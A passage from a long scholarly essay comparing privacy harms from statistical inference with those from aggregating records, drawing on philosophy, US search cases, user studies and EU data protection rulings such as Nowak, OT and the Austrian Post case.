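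The principle depends heavily on the word "legitimately". Mainz suggests that if Tom had asked about the dialysis to trick Smith into revealing his kidney disease, Tom might have obtained the information illegitimately. He also calls Facebook's collection of non-members' details from other people's contact lists "questionable at best". A company that collects data in similar ways could not rely on his principle.

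A deeper problem is the assumption that a series of innocent steps must have an innocent result. The woman hiding from a violent former partner is a counterexample, at least for anyone who agrees with Solove about aggregation. Everyone who published a record about her did so legitimately, yet someone who puts the records together still seems to intrude on her. Mainz could reply that only what this person does with the compiled records is wrong, but he would then have to say the same of every dossier, not just of inferences.

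Lauritz Munch (2021) argues in *Don't Look* that there is no principled reason to treat evidence from statistical inferences differently from evidence obtained by X-raying private property, which is a clear privacy violation. Suppose one snoop takes a blurred X-ray of your safe and becomes 85 per cent sure that it contains a love letter. Another becomes equally sure by feeding your public habits into an algorithm. People object to the X-ray because the snoop might misuse the information, for example, or because they want some control over how others see them. Munch points out that these reasons apply to the algorithm too.

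The best objection is that the two kinds of evidence relate differently to the facts about you. The X-ray would have looked different if the safe had been empty, but Tim's model would have given the same answer if Jones had been a Democrat with the same truck. Bun and colleagues make a similar point when they say that a prediction is not about the individual. Many philosophers of law think this kind of difference explains why courts shouldn't convict people on statistics alone.

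As the objection shows, a prediction is a different kind of evidence, but it can still do harm. An employer who wants to avoid hiring pregnant women can use either kind. Munch's comparison is also limited, because he claims equality only where the evidence is about equally strong, and most of the commercial inferences that researchers have checked are much weaker than an X-ray.

Mainz and Munch disagree less than their conclusions suggest. In their joint paper, *To Believe, or Not to Believe* (2023), they argue that a person loses some privacy whenever someone else perceives her personal matters or forms a well-supported belief about them, even if that belief is inferred. Mainz can consistently say that Tom's conclusion reduces Smith's privacy without violating his right to it. Similarly, a passer-by who sees someone fall over in the street learns something embarrassing without wronging anyone.

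### False and uncertain inferences

The supermarket in the earlier example was 61 per cent sure that each of 245 customers was pregnant, and it was wrong about 95 of them. The accounts differ on whether it could have violated the privacy of those 95, or of the 150 who were pregnant.

| Account | A false inference | A true inference held with about 60% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Differential privacy | A breach only if it depends too much on her own record | The same |
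| Dalenius's test | No disclosure, since the guess got worse | A disclosure if the guess was worse before |
| Rumbold and Wilson | Unclear | Can infringe her right if she evidently wanted secrecy |
| Mainz | No violation | No violation if the data came legitimately |
| Munch | Left open | Can be a violation, like an equally uncertain X-ray |
| Mühlhoff | A violation if it leads to an adverse decision | The same |

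Some of these answers require interpretation. Rumbold and Wilson write about information that a person kept private, which suggests that an inference must be true to violate privacy. But they base the right to privacy on a person's interest in controlling how she presents herself, and a false rumour of pregnancy damages that interest as much as a true one. Mainz finds it strange that a false belief could violate someone's privacy, and he assumes that the people in his examples infer correctly. Mühlhoff thinks a wrong prediction can violate privacy, because it can still lead to unequal treatment.

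Munch considers a gay man who, on the evidence other people have, is very probably not gay. One could say that he has lost no privacy because the evidence is misleading, or that others have discovered a real fact about him, which is how likely he is not to be gay given that evidence. The second answer seems strained, because a probability based on, say, his shopping is as much a fact about the shopping and the model as about him, and a better model would give a different number. If he wants to keep his orientation private, he may even be glad of the mistake. A man wrongly taken to be gay could have a serious complaint, but it would be that people believe something false about him, not that he has lost privacy.

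In American law, the tort of false light treats some misleading claims about a person as a privacy wrong, but only if someone publicises them. An unpublished score in a company's database would not qualify.

Saying that an inference is uncertain is a weaker defence against a privacy complaint than saying it is false. When researchers showed they could reconstruct census records from published tables, some critics replied that nobody could know which reconstructed records were accurate. Desfontaines, who also signed the 2021 statement, calls that argument "overly optimistic". A burglar who photographs your diary invades your privacy even if he can read only 60 per cent of it.

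However, a confidence of 60 per cent doesn't show how much someone has learned unless we also know the base rate. In a town where 60 per cent of people vote Republican, someone who is 60 per cent sure that you do has learned nothing about you except that you live there. The supermarket's estimate rose from 5 to 61 per cent, so it learned a great deal about a woman who had told nobody. A theory that counts uncertain inferences as violations therefore needs to account for how far the evidence moved the estimate and how sensitive the trait is, as well as the final estimate.

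### Inference in the American courts

American judges have faced a version of this question in police search cases. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), federal agents suspected that Danny Kyllo was growing marijuana at home in Oregon. They scanned the house with a thermal imager from a car across the street and found that the garage roof and one wall were unusually hot. They inferred that he was using powerful lamps, and used the scan, along with tips and electricity bills, to get a warrant.

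The Supreme Court held by five votes to four that the scan was a search. Justice John Paul Stevens argued in dissent that the imager had measured only heat on the outside of the house, and that everything about the inside was inference. He added that a neighbour could have drawn a similar conclusion from snow melting faster on one part of the roof. Justice Antonin Scalia answered for the majority that even a radar image taken through a wall needs interpreting. He rejected the idea that "inference insulates a search", citing a 1984 case in which police had inferred from a radio beeper that a can of ether was inside a house.

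In a footnote, Scalia agreed with Stevens that an inference by itself is not a search. The scan was unlawful without a warrant because of the measurement. This resembles Mainz's principle, since the wrong lies in how the police got their information. But the majority also cared about what the heat could reveal. A wall's temperature is of little interest in itself, and measuring it counted as a search because it disclosed something about the inside of a home.

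Later courts have used *Kyllo* mainly to stop governments from excusing data collection by arguing that the data need interpretation. The Supreme Court did this in *Carpenter*, where the government had argued that phone location records were too imprecise to matter. In 2018 a federal appeals court considered electricity meters in Naperville, Illinois, that recorded each home's consumption every 15 minutes. Such readings can indicate when people are at home and which appliances they use. The court held that collecting them was a search, but a reasonable one, because the city wanted the data to run its electricity supply, not to prosecute anyone.

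In 2021 another appeals court ruled on planes that photographed most of Baltimore during the day. People appeared only as dots, so the city's police argued that the pictures identified nobody. The court answered that officers could identify people by following their dots home, and it ruled that accessing the pictures was a search.

In each of these cases, the government had collected new and revealing data about the people concerned. None of the rulings stops the police from applying a pattern learned from other people to records they already hold lawfully, in order to predict something those records don't contain. Under Scalia's footnote, such a prediction is an inference rather than a search.

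## Whether inferring is worse than aggregating

Suppose an employer learns that a job applicant is pregnant and rejects her for it. The employer might have bought a clinic's supposedly anonymous records and matched them with a voter roll, or it might have predicted the pregnancy from her shopping. If it is equally sure either way, she loses the same job for the same reason. Anyone who thinks inference is more serious than aggregation has to identify something about the prediction, apart from the rejection, that makes it worse than matching the records.

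### Keeping quiet

People have always been able to keep a fact private simply by telling nobody. This works against aggregation when nobody has recorded the fact, because it can't appear in any file. A woman who takes a pregnancy test at home leaves no result for a data broker to find, but a supermarket may still predict the result from what she buys the following week. Tufekci makes this point about discretion, and it seems to set inference apart from aggregation.

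However, silence has never protected people much against aggregation either. Shops, phone companies and land registries create records whether or not people choose to disclose anything. The property register published the address of the woman hiding from a violent former partner, even though she had told nobody where she lived.

Tufekci's argument therefore holds only for facts that nobody has written down, such as an early pregnancy, an unspoken belief or an undiagnosed illness. These include some of the facts people guard most carefully. Inference partly removes a protection that aggregation leaves in place for such facts. A woman the supermarket rates as 61 per cent likely to be pregnant can still deny it, which is much harder for someone whose medical record has been found.

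### Knowing about an inference and contesting it

A person who finds someone else's bankruptcy in her file can ask for the court record, which will settle the matter. The supermarket's customer would find it harder to challenge its pregnancy estimate. The list of her purchases is accurate, and not being pregnant wouldn't prove the estimate wrong, because 39 per cent of women with the same purchases aren't pregnant either. To show that the formula was faulty, she would need data about those other women.

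She also has to suspect the inference before she can object to it. Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond PII*, tested how well people can do this by showing 240 American adults short computer-generated comments. From each comment, a language model could infer one of eight traits, such as age, occupation or place of birth. The participants rated how likely a model was to infer each trait. Their ratings identified the right one 48 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent for random ratings. They did best on location, at 67 per cent, and worst on occupation, at 21 per cent. Frequent chatbot users did no better than the rest.

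Wang and colleagues then revealed the inferred trait and asked the participants to rewrite the comment so that a model could no longer infer it. The participants' rewrites succeeded 28 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for ChatGPT's. The most common method was to reword the comment, which often left the clue in place. For example, a model inferred that one writer was a taxi driver from a mention of driving people around. A participant changed this to giving people rides, and the model still inferred the job. The participants knew they were looking for privacy risks, so people are probably less alert in ordinary conversation.

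These results suggest a difference between inferring and aggregating. Someone who sees every record an aggregator holds about her can judge fairly well what it knows, but not what a model could infer from those records. People seem to want that information. In a survey of 368 people, Engelmann, Scheibe and colleagues (2022), in *Social Media Profiling Continues to Partake in the Development of Formalistic Self-Concepts*, found that respondents wanted to see and understand what platforms had concluded about them. They said they would correct mistakes but showed no clear wish to manage their profiles beyond that.

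But data brokers also compile files without telling people, and a citizen with an outdated code in the Social Security Administration's database may not learn of it until a state questions her right to vote. Inference doesn't have to be secret either, since a company can show people the traits it has assigned to them, as Facebook did with its lists of interests. The difference is a good reason to require companies to disclose their inferences as well as their records. It doesn't show that an inference is worse than a hidden file, since a company could disclose both or neither.

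### Weaknesses people don't know they have

A third argument concerns facts that even the person doesn't know. If a company can predict depression before its clinical onset, as Tufekci suggested, it may learn of someone's illness before that person does. People can't hide a weakness they are unaware of, or notice when someone is exploiting it. A casino that predicted which customers were about to develop a gambling problem could send them free bets when the bets were most likely to harm them.

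Aggregation can do something similar, however. Suppose a bank adds up a customer's payments to betting websites and finds that she lost £4,000 last year. She made each payment herself, but she may never have added them up and might have guessed £1,000. The bank needs only her own records to calculate the total, without training a model on other people's data or predicting anything. A casino that bought the total would learn of a weakness she didn't know about, with more certainty than most models could provide.

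Inference can still reveal more than aggregation, because it can identify a weakness that hasn't yet left a direct trace. Whether that is bad for her depends on who finds out. A doctor could use the same prediction to treat her early, and many people would want to know. The argument is a good reason to worry about casinos with predictive models, but a weak reason to think that inference is always worse than aggregation.

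Engelmann and colleagues also suggest that an inference might change how people see themselves. They draw on philosophers such as Harry Frankfurt and Charles Taylor, who thought that people partly shape who they are by reflecting on their desires and deciding which to endorse. A platform can label someone "anxious" without any such reflection on her part. If it shows her the label, she may come to believe it, so the transparency that people ask for might increase the platform's influence over them.

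The survey's respondents thought platforms could accurately judge important parts of their identity but did not believe this would change how they saw themselves. That is weak evidence either way, since people are often poor judges of what influences them. A file of true records can also change how someone sees herself, as it might for the customer who learns about the £4,000.

### Other people's consent

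The argument that fits inference best is about consent. Barocas and Nissenbaum (2014), in *Big Data's End Run Around Procedural Privacy Protections*, point out that when a few people disclose a trait, they expose everyone who shares their more visible traits. They call this the "tyranny of the minority", because the few who consent in effect choose for the majority. Their example is Target's pregnancy model, which drew on the women in the company's baby-shower registry, who must have been a tiny share of its customers.

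The minority can be small. For example, suppose a supermarket has a million card holders, 5 per cent of whom are pregnant, and 30 per cent of the pregnant card holders have switched to unscented soap. The supermarket estimates the 30 per cent figure from a survey.

| Card holders who answer | Pregnant women among them | Typical error in the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 | 6.5 percentage points |
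| 10,000 | 500 | 2 percentage points |
| 100,000 | 5,000 | 0.6 percentage points |

Once one customer in a hundred has answered, the supermarket knows the pattern well enough to use it. If those who answered were typical, the other 990,000 could all refuse with little effect on the predictions about them. As Barocas and Nissenbaum argue, withholding consent loses its value as the people who do consent become a more representative sample.

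Other people's disclosures can even make a person's silence informative. Suppose an insurer has 100 customers, 20 of whom smoke, and offers a discount to anyone who tests as a non-smoker. If 72 of the 80 non-smokers take the test, the remaining 28 customers include all 20 smokers. The insurer can now be 71 per cent sure that a given one of them smokes, up from 20 per cent. The eight non-smokers who valued their privacy now look like smokers because the others took the test.

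Other people also decide what goes into a person's aggregated file, as when a friend uploads a contact list or a running club publishes its results. But she can ask them to stop passing on facts about her. The women in Target's registry disclosed only their own due dates, and nobody could reasonably ask them to keep quiet so that Target couldn't infer pregnancy in strangers who also buy unscented lotion. Someone who objects to an inference can therefore complain only to the company that made it.

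Medical research depends on the same arrangement, though, as the defenders of differential privacy pointed out, so the arrangement can't be wrong in itself. Barocas and Nissenbaum don't claim otherwise, and they hold up medical research as a model because an ethics board judges a study's risks and benefits before anyone receives a consent form. They argue that privacy protection has relied too heavily on consent and anonymity, and that someone also has to decide which uses of data are acceptable at all. Their argument is about which safeguards fail against inference, and it would hold even if inference were no worse than aggregation. They also write that inference will be "as serious a threat to privacy" as re-identifying people in anonymous records, once organisations are confident enough to act on what they infer. Re-identification usually works by joining records, so two of the best-known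 critics of inference consider it as serious as aggregation, not more so.

### What a joined file can do

Aggregation can also make people feel exposed and powerless. Chen and colleagues describe a post on the Chinese social media platform Xiaohongshu by a student who had taken part in several competitions. The university published articles giving the student's class, subject and photograph, despite the student's objections. Years of such articles then became searchable on the messaging app WeChat, where a name and a region were enough to find someone. Chen and colleagues used a language model to sort the post's 2,159 comments and found that the most prominent feeling was helplessness. They chose the post because of the strong reaction to it, so it can't show how common the feeling is. But the student was complaining about published facts that anyone could now find, not about a prediction.

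Joined records are also usually more certain than inferences, and some harms require certainty. A stalker, for example, needs an address. GPT-4 could tell from one phrase that a writer lived in Melbourne, but about five million other people live there. Joining a staff directory to a property register can reveal the exact address. Models that locate photographs may eventually do the same, which would make them just as dangerous, but for now accurate records are usually more useful to someone who wants to hurt a particular person.

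Inferences are less certain than aggregated facts, but they can still do harm because they misrepresent people as well as expose them. Aggregation tends to be more dangerous for someone whose safety depends on a fact staying hidden, while inference tends to be more dangerous for someone who resembles a group that employers or insurers want to avoid, whether or not she belongs to it.

The comparison also depends on where aggregation ends. Tufekci's "environmental voter" may be someone who only subscribes to a conservation magazine, so the campaign has to infer the person's views from the subscription. In this case, Tufekci is contrasting a crude inference with a refined one. If inferring undisclosed views is the more serious act, her example of profiling already involves it. Her other example, a survey answer, requires no such inference, but a campaign that sorted people only by their survey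 answers would know little about most voters.

### Harm, risk and differences of degree

Solove (2024), in *Data Is What Data Does*, gives a more general reason not to rank inferring and aggregating. He criticises laws that give extra protection to certain categories of data, such as health or religion, because most ordinary data can now support inferences about those categories. The extra protection therefore either covers nearly everything or misses the data that matters. He concludes that "nothing meaningful for regulation can be determined solely by looking at the data itself", and that protection should depend instead on the harm and risk involved in collecting, using and transferring data.

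On this view, an address that a shop sells to a stalker needs far more protection than a pregnancy prediction that the shop uses to choose coupons, which may need little. A rule that treated inferred data as more dangerous than recorded data would repeat the mistake Solove describes, because it would judge data by its origin.

Solove's argument is less damaging to Tufekci's proposal to regulate inference itself, because inferring is something an organisation does, and an act can be risky even if its products have nothing in common. Solove also counts risks that arise before anyone uses the data, so an inference can count as risky before the employer rejects the applicant. But he would still ask for evidence that inferring a trait creates more risk than finding it in a file, and whether it does will vary from case to case.

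A defender of stricter rules could accept that inferring differs from aggregating only in degree, since the law often sets different rules for different amounts of the same thing. A driver with a little alcohol in her blood commits no offence, but one with slightly more may lose her licence. Such rules work best when officials can measure the quantity and the danger rises with it. They work badly when nobody can say where the line should fall, which was Justice Kagan's complaint about deciding how many hours of location data are too many.

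One possible measure of how much an observer learns about a hidden trait is the change in the odds that a person has it. We can apply this measure to the earlier examples if we assume that matching the clinic's list with the voter roll links a person to the right diagnosis 95 per cent of the time.

| What someone does | Probability before | Probability after | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
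| Sees that a shopper switched to unscented soap | 5% | 14% | 3 |
| Uses a medical model that flags a person as ill | 3% | 20% | 8 |
| Combines all three signs of pregnancy | 5% | 61% | 30 |
| Matches a clinic's list with a voter roll | 3% | 95% | about 600 |

If a rule set a threshold for how much an act changes what someone knows, it would cover the match before any of the inferences. A difference of degree can therefore justify a stricter rule, but that rule would apply to any large change in what someone knows, which both inferring and aggregating can produce.

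Scale is a better reason to treat inference differently. Someone can match the clinic's patients only if the clinic releases its list. A supermarket with a pregnancy model can score every woman who has a loyalty card, then build another model for divorce or debt, without needing a record of the trait for any of the women it scores. That could justify stricter rules for organisations that score millions of people, even if each prediction is a smaller intrusion than one successful match. By the same reasoning, a government that joined every citizen's records would need stricter rules.

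### What people object to

In *Why Am I Seeing This Ad?*, Kim, Barasz and John (2019) asked people which practices they mind. They expected people to judge companies by the standards friends apply to each other's secrets. Someone who tells two friends that she is trying to lose weight may still be annoyed if one of them tells the other, or if a third friend guesses and says so. Her friends learn nothing that she wouldn't have told them, but the information reaches them in the wrong way.

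In the first study, 149 people read 30 ways Facebook might choose advertisements and rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that it should use each one. The answers formed four groups.

| Where the information came from | Average rating |
|---|---|
| The same website | 4.58 |
| A different website | 3.05 |
| The user stated it | 4.08 |
| The company inferred it | 3.11 |

People objected to inferred attributes almost exactly as much as to data from other websites, and the averages are comparable because the same people rated all four groups. Data from other websites is only a rough proxy for aggregated data, though. A company that uses one record from another website has moved it from its original setting but may not have combined it with anything.

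Kim and colleagues then ran two experiments to see whether telling people about these practices made an advertisement less appealing. In each, they randomly divided people into three groups. One saw the advertisement without an explanation, one saw it with an explanation that people tend to accept, and one with an explanation that people tend to dislike. Participants rated their interest in visiting the website and buying from it, again from 1 to 7.

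| | Study 2: tracking | Study 3: inference |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 449 | 348 |
| Task beforehand | Browsing films | Filling in a shopper profile |
| Advertisement | Online bookshop | Online art gallery |
| Interest with no explanation | 3.87 | 2.96 |
| Accepted explanation | 3.56 (clicks on this website) | 3.10 (what you stated) |
| Disliked explanation | 2.83 (clicks on another website) | 2.52 (what we inferred) |
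| Fall from no explanation to disliked explanation | 1.04 | 0.44 |

Interest fell more than twice as far for tracking as for inference, but this is only weak evidence that people mind tracking more, because the experiments were separate and differed in almost every other respect. The art gallery appealed to people less from the start, so interest in it had less room to fall. The tracking message also described something specific that participants had just done, while the inference message left out what the company had inferred. People might have reacted differently to a message that mentioned an inference about their health or sexual orientation.

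Everyone in the third study, including those who saw no explanation, had also just read that marketers infer things from what people click on. The message may have reminded them of something already on their minds, which would make the fall look smaller. To rank the two practices, researchers would have to randomly assign people to one message or the other, with the same task and advertisement.

The experiments show that each practice puts people off. Expecting a badly chosen advertisement probably doesn't explain the reaction to inference. When Kim and colleagues asked other people beforehand how well such an advertisement would suit them, their answers did not differ significantly between stated and inferred information. In later studies, including two on a real loyalty programme's website, an explanation that people found acceptable made advertisements more effective when people trusted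 the platform. However, all these results concern interest in a product, and people may dislike a harmless practice or overlook a dangerous one.

A survey by Chen and colleagues seems to offer the ranking that these experiments don't. The researchers, who also built the agent that compiled dossiers on academics, asked 60 people to imagine a stranger looking into them in six situations, including dating, online gaming and work. For each situation, the participants rated how invasive it would be for the stranger to find three kinds of information:

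- facts stated outright, such as an email address
- facts inferred from a single source, such as a city guessed from a phrase in a blog post
- conclusions drawn from several sources that none of them contains alone.

The ratings rose from each kind to the next, and participants considered the third significantly worse than the second. This doesn't show that aggregation is worse than inference, because the third kind involves both. In the paper's main example, someone posts a screenshot of a conference acceptance email with the name covered up. Another post mentions good food near campus and shows the city. The investigator infers the university, because the city has only one, and then looks through the conference's public list for a first author from there. Finding the name takes both an inference and a match, so the survey can't show which of them participants minded.

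The participants also disagreed about whether systematic profiling from public data was an invasion at all, and their answers spread across the whole scale. The participants came from university mailing lists and academic networks, and about seven in ten were men, so other groups might answer differently.

Chen and colleagues also asked people to rate how sensitive various topics were, from 1 to 7. Health and finances scored 7.0, location 6.9 and contact details 6.8, while personality and beliefs scored 5.8 and professional accomplishments 3.1. The researchers write elsewhere in the paper that most categories scored between 4 and 5, which doesn't fit these figures, so the scores are best treated as a rough ranking. By that ranking, people worried more about a stranger finding their home address, which is usually on record, than about a stranger working out their personality, which usually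 has to be inferred.

The subject mattered much less in the study by Wang and colleagues, where people were about equally concerned whichever trait a model had inferred. Twenty-eight per cent of participants were not at all concerned about any of the four inferences they saw, and 44 per cent were at least slightly concerned about all four. The comments were not about the participants themselves, and the recipient was a chatbot, which is a less obvious threat than a stranger who knows your address.

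### Estimating someone's age

Age checks are a difficult case for anyone who thinks inference is always worse. A video website that has to keep children away from certain material can ask every user for an identity document, or estimate each user's age from behaviour it already records. In 2025 YouTube began estimating the ages of some American users from signals such as the videos they search for and how long they have had an account. Users it wrongly identifies as children can prove their age with an identity document, a credit card or a selfie.

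The website only needs to know whether the user is an adult, but an identity document also shows a name, a photograph, an exact date of birth and often an address. A behavioural estimate gives the website a probability about one fairly mundane fact. Suppose the website has a million users, 100,000 of them under 18, and its model flags 90 per cent of the children and 5 per cent of the adults as under 18.

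| | Documents for everyone | Estimate first, documents if flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Adults asked for a document | 900,000 | 45,000 |
| Children not flagged by the model | – | 10,000 |

The estimate spares 855,000 adults from showing identity documents. It also has every feature critics object to. The users never stated their age, they can't tell which videos count against them, and the website learned the pattern from other people. Many adults would probably still prefer it to showing documents, especially if they didn't want their name attached to something embarrassing they were watching.

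Adults whom the model gets wrong may be worse off, because they have to disclose the information that the estimate was supposed to make unnecessary. In October 2025 the chat platform Discord said attackers might have obtained photographs of about 70,000 users' identity documents from a contractor that had used them to review appeals about age. Collecting documents only from people who appeal reduces the number that can be stolen, but not to zero.

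Estimating age is also more intrusive than its single answer suggests, because the website has to analyse what every user watches. With a different training population, it could use the same records to estimate sexual orientation. A user who shows a document at least knows what she has disclosed. The case for estimating age is therefore much stronger if the website already needs the data for another purpose, keeps only the estimated age, and doesn't pass it to advertisers.

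A third method could be less intrusive than either. A bank or government that already knows someone's date of birth can issue a digital credential that confirms only that she is over 18. If the credential also keeps the issuer from learning where she uses it, she can deliberately disclose that one fact to a website, which gets a reliable answer without her name or an analysis of her viewing. Nobody has to infer the fact or combine it with other data.

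## How data protection law treats inferred attributes

The GDPR gives people rights over their personal data, which it defines as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". A customer's name and purchases clearly fit that definition. But a supermarket might argue that its estimate of a 61 per cent chance that she is pregnant is only an opinion, or a statistic about shoppers like her, so she has no right to see or correct it. The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, has dealt with versions of this argument since 2014.

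### Whether an inference is personal data

In *YS and Others* (2014), three applicants for residence permits in the Netherlands asked for the internal memos about their cases. In such a memo, a case officer sets out facts about the applicant and a legal analysis for the official who makes the decision. The Court held that the facts were personal data but the analysis was not, because it was at most information about how the officer had applied the law. An applicant can't check a legal argument the way she can check whether the memo gives her correct age.

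After that ruling, a company could argue that its predictions were analysis too, but *Nowak* (2017) made that much harder. Nowak, a trainee accountant, had failed an exam and wanted to see his marked script. The Court held that both his answers and the examiner's comments were his personal data, and that opinions and assessments can qualify if their content, purpose or effect links them to a particular person. The pregnancy estimate easily meets this test, because it is about the customer and the supermarket uses it to decide what to send her. In *FF* (2023), a case about an Austrian credit agency, the Court added that personal data include information an organisation produces by processing other data, such as a creditworthiness assessment.

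No customer can claim the formula behind the estimate as her data, however, because the weight it gives to unscented soap doesn't relate to any one customer. In Tufekci's scenario about residents' walking patterns, the link between gait and depression would normally fall outside the GDPR for the same reason. But the law applies once the company uses the link to assess an identifiable person.

### What a person can do about an inference

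The customer can ask the supermarket for a copy of her estimate and for any available information about its source. She can also find out who has received it. In *RW v Österreichische Post* (2023), the Court held that a company must normally name the actual recipients of someone's data if asked, rather than just list categories such as "advertisers".

Correcting the estimate is harder. The GDPR lets people correct inaccurate data, but a customer who isn't pregnant hasn't shown that the 61 per cent figure was wrong. The Article 29 Working Party's guidelines on profiling give a similar example, in which a surgery's computer puts a patient in the group most likely to develop heart disease. Even if the patient never develops it, the profile may have been statistically correct. The patient can, however, add a statement to the file, for instance with the results of a more detailed examination.

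*Nowak* also offers little help to someone who disputes a judgement. The Court said that a candidate can't use the right to correction to change wrong answers after the exam. The script would be inaccurate if someone had mixed up two candidates' papers, or if the comments didn't record what the examiner thought. By the same logic, the customer could have her estimate corrected if the supermarket had used another shopper's purchases. European law therefore makes it easier to correct a mistake in joining records than a weak prediction.

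Often the customer would do better to get rid of the estimate. If the supermarket uses it for direct marketing, she has an absolute right to object, and the supermarket must stop. For other purposes, the supermarket can sometimes continue despite her objection if it shows compelling reasons that outweigh her interests. Erasing the estimate without objecting might achieve little, because the supermarket would still have her purchases and could calculate the same figure again.

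### When an inference is special category data

Article 9 of the GDPR gives stricter protection to special category data, including data about health, political opinions, religion and sexual orientation. A company can often use ordinary personal data without consent by relying on its "legitimate interests", provided the person's interests don't outweigh them. That isn't enough for special category data, which Article 9 bans companies from using unless an exception applies. For most commercial purposes, the only realistic exception is explicit consent.

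In *OT* (2022), the Court considered whether data can fall under the ban if they reveal a trait only indirectly. A Lithuanian anti-corruption law required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their interests, and an ethics commission published the declarations online. Each named the official's spouse or partner. A partner's name isn't sensitive in itself, but readers can usually infer the official's sexual orientation from it. The Court therefore held that publishing the name counts as processing special category data. Its reasoning covers information that emerges by deduction or cross-referencing, so it applies to both operations that Tufekci separates.

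*Meta v Bundeskartellamt* (2023) arose after Germany's competition authority barred Facebook from combining users' accounts, without their consent, with data about what they did on other websites. The Court held that visiting a website about a sensitive subject, and registering or placing an order there, can reveal special category data. The ban on processing such data applies whether or not the information is correct, and whether or not the company was trying to obtain it. A man whom Facebook wrongly took to be gay would therefore have the same protection as one it was right about, although under most philosophical accounts of privacy the two cases differ.

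In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), the Court applied similar reasoning to inferences that are only probable. It held that orders from an online pharmacy are health data even when the medicines don't need a prescription. A certain degree of probability that the medicine is for the buyer is enough, even though the buyer may be ordering for someone else.

The Court hasn't said how probable an inference must be before data counts as revealing a sensitive trait. In the supermarket example, switching to unscented soap raises the chance of pregnancy from 5 to 14 per cent. If that is enough to reveal a customer's health, almost any till receipt is special category data, and shops would need explicit consent to keep one. A narrower rule might cover the pregnancy estimate, but cover the receipts only once someone uses them to make that estimate. That is hard to reconcile with the ruling that the company's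 aim makes no difference. *Explaining special category data* (Rijo, 2026) describes the same difficulty in online advertising, where companies exchange ordinary signals that can support inferences about sensitive traits.

### The Austrian Post case

From 2017, Österreichische Post, Austria's postal company, used an algorithm to estimate the political affinities of the country's population from social and demographic criteria. It sold addresses to organisations that wanted to target their advertising. The algorithm gave one man, whom the court papers call UI, a high affinity with a particular party. He had never told the company how he voted, and he had not agreed to the processing. The company had not passed his estimate on to anyone, but he found the supposed affinity insulting and said the affair had upset him, left him feeling exposed and made him lose trust in the company.

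Someone with a "high affinity" for a party may still be unlikely to support it. If a party wins 20 per cent of the vote nationally but 40 per cent among people of a certain age and income, a company could label everyone in that group a likely supporter for marketing purposes, although most of them vote for someone else. Österreichische Post argued that its affinities were statistical forecasts about groups, much as defenders of differential privacy say that a prediction is not about the individual. The Austrian courts nevertheless treated UI's estimate as personal data about his political opinions and ordered the company to stop processing it. The Supreme Court upheld the order in 2021.

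UI also wanted €1,000 for his distress. Two Austrian courts refused, and the Supreme Court asked the EU Court for guidance. In *UI v Österreichische Post* (C-300/21), decided in May 2023, the EU Court ruled that an infringement of the GDPR doesn't by itself entitle anyone to compensation. The person must also have suffered damage as a result. But the damage, including distress, need not reach any minimum level of seriousness. The Court left it to the Austrian courts to decide whether UI had suffered any damage and what it was worth.

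UI could therefore stop the processing without proving that the estimate was false or that anyone had used it against him. Having the estimate corrected would have suited him less, because he might have had to tell the company which party he actually supported. The company ultimately received a €16 million penalty in separate proceedings over the same practice, according to *Text of the internal draft amendments on the GDPR and ePrivacy* by noyb, an Austrian campaign group that brings many privacy cases.

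The order against Österreichische Post shows that an inference can break European law before anyone acts on it, but not that the law treats inference as worse than aggregation. The company would have broken the same article by copying UI's name from a stolen list of party members, and that entry would have been much more reliable.

### A right to reasonable inferences

These rights let people object to the use of their data, but rarely let them dispute the reasoning behind conclusions drawn from it. In *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (*Columbia Business Law Review*, 2019), Wachter and Mittelstadt call inferences "economy class" personal data. They argue that the rights to see, correct, erase, object to and transfer data are all weaker for inferences, often because companies can invoke trade secrets or intellectual property. They blame the EU Court's case law, including *YS* and *Nowak*,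 for treating data protection as a check on what goes into an assessment. Under those rulings, anyone who disputes the assessment itself has to rely on other laws, such as those governing exams or immigration.

Wachter and Mittelstadt propose a new right covering "high-risk" inferences. An inference is high-risk if it invades privacy or damages someone's reputation, or if it is hard to verify, because it is a prediction or an opinion, and an organisation uses it for an important decision. The organisation would have to justify such inferences before making them, and people could challenge unreasonable ones afterwards.

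Suppose a life insurer wants to infer from shopping records which applicants smoke, and charge those people more.

| What the insurer must justify in advance | What it might say | How an applicant might challenge it |
|---|---|---|
| Why the data are an acceptable basis | Shopping reflects people's habits | Nobody expects groceries to affect their premium |
| Why the inference is relevant and acceptable for this purpose | Smoking shortens lives | The insurer could ask applicants, or test them |
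| Whether the data and method are accurate and reliable | 90 per cent of those it labels smokers do smoke | She buys cigarettes for her father |

The proposal in the third row would give people a new protection by requiring the supermarket to test its pregnancy formula and disclose how often it was wrong before relying on it for anything important.

Wachter and Mittelstadt accept that the right would have to compete with trade secrets, intellectual property, freedom of expression and the freedom to conduct a business. If the insurer explains exactly which purchases count, competitors can copy its model and smokers can avoid detection by paying cash for cigarettes. The insurer could probably disclose the kind of data it uses and its error rates without revealing the formula, although this would tell applicants less. The free speech objection is that an inference is an opinion about someone,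 and people don't usually need to justify their opinions in advance. That objection is stronger when a journalist speculates about a minister's health than when an insurer sets prices.

It is also unclear who would decide whether a basis is "normatively acceptable". Insurers and their customers will disagree about whether grocery purchases are, and statistics can't settle that. Yet the proposal depends on these judgements, because an accurate model of sexual orientation would pass the third test and still expose people. Legislators could list unacceptable bases and purposes, which would be clearer, but the list would soon need updating.

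European courts have also closed part of the gap since 2019. In *FF*, the court confirmed that assessments of people are personal data, and in *OT* and *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* it held that Article 9 covers data that reveal sensitive attributes indirectly. Wachter and Mittelstadt had already written that the legal status of inferences was not the most important issue. None of these rulings gives people a general right to contest a company's reasoning.

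The three tests would be just as useful for joined records. A state that removes people from its voter roll because of an old citizenship code should also have to show that the code is relevant and reliable, even though no model predicted anything. Wachter and Mittelstadt have good reasons to start with inferences, which are harder for people to foresee and check, but their tests don't depend on inference being a special kind of wrong.

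### The draft that would have excluded deductions

In November 2025 the EU came close to treating inferred traits differently from recorded ones in law. The European Commission was preparing to propose the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes meant to simplify the EU's digital rules. Under a leaked draft that noyb analysed, most of Article 9 would have applied only to data that "directly reveals" a trait in relation to a specific person. Genetic and biometric data would have kept their existing protection.

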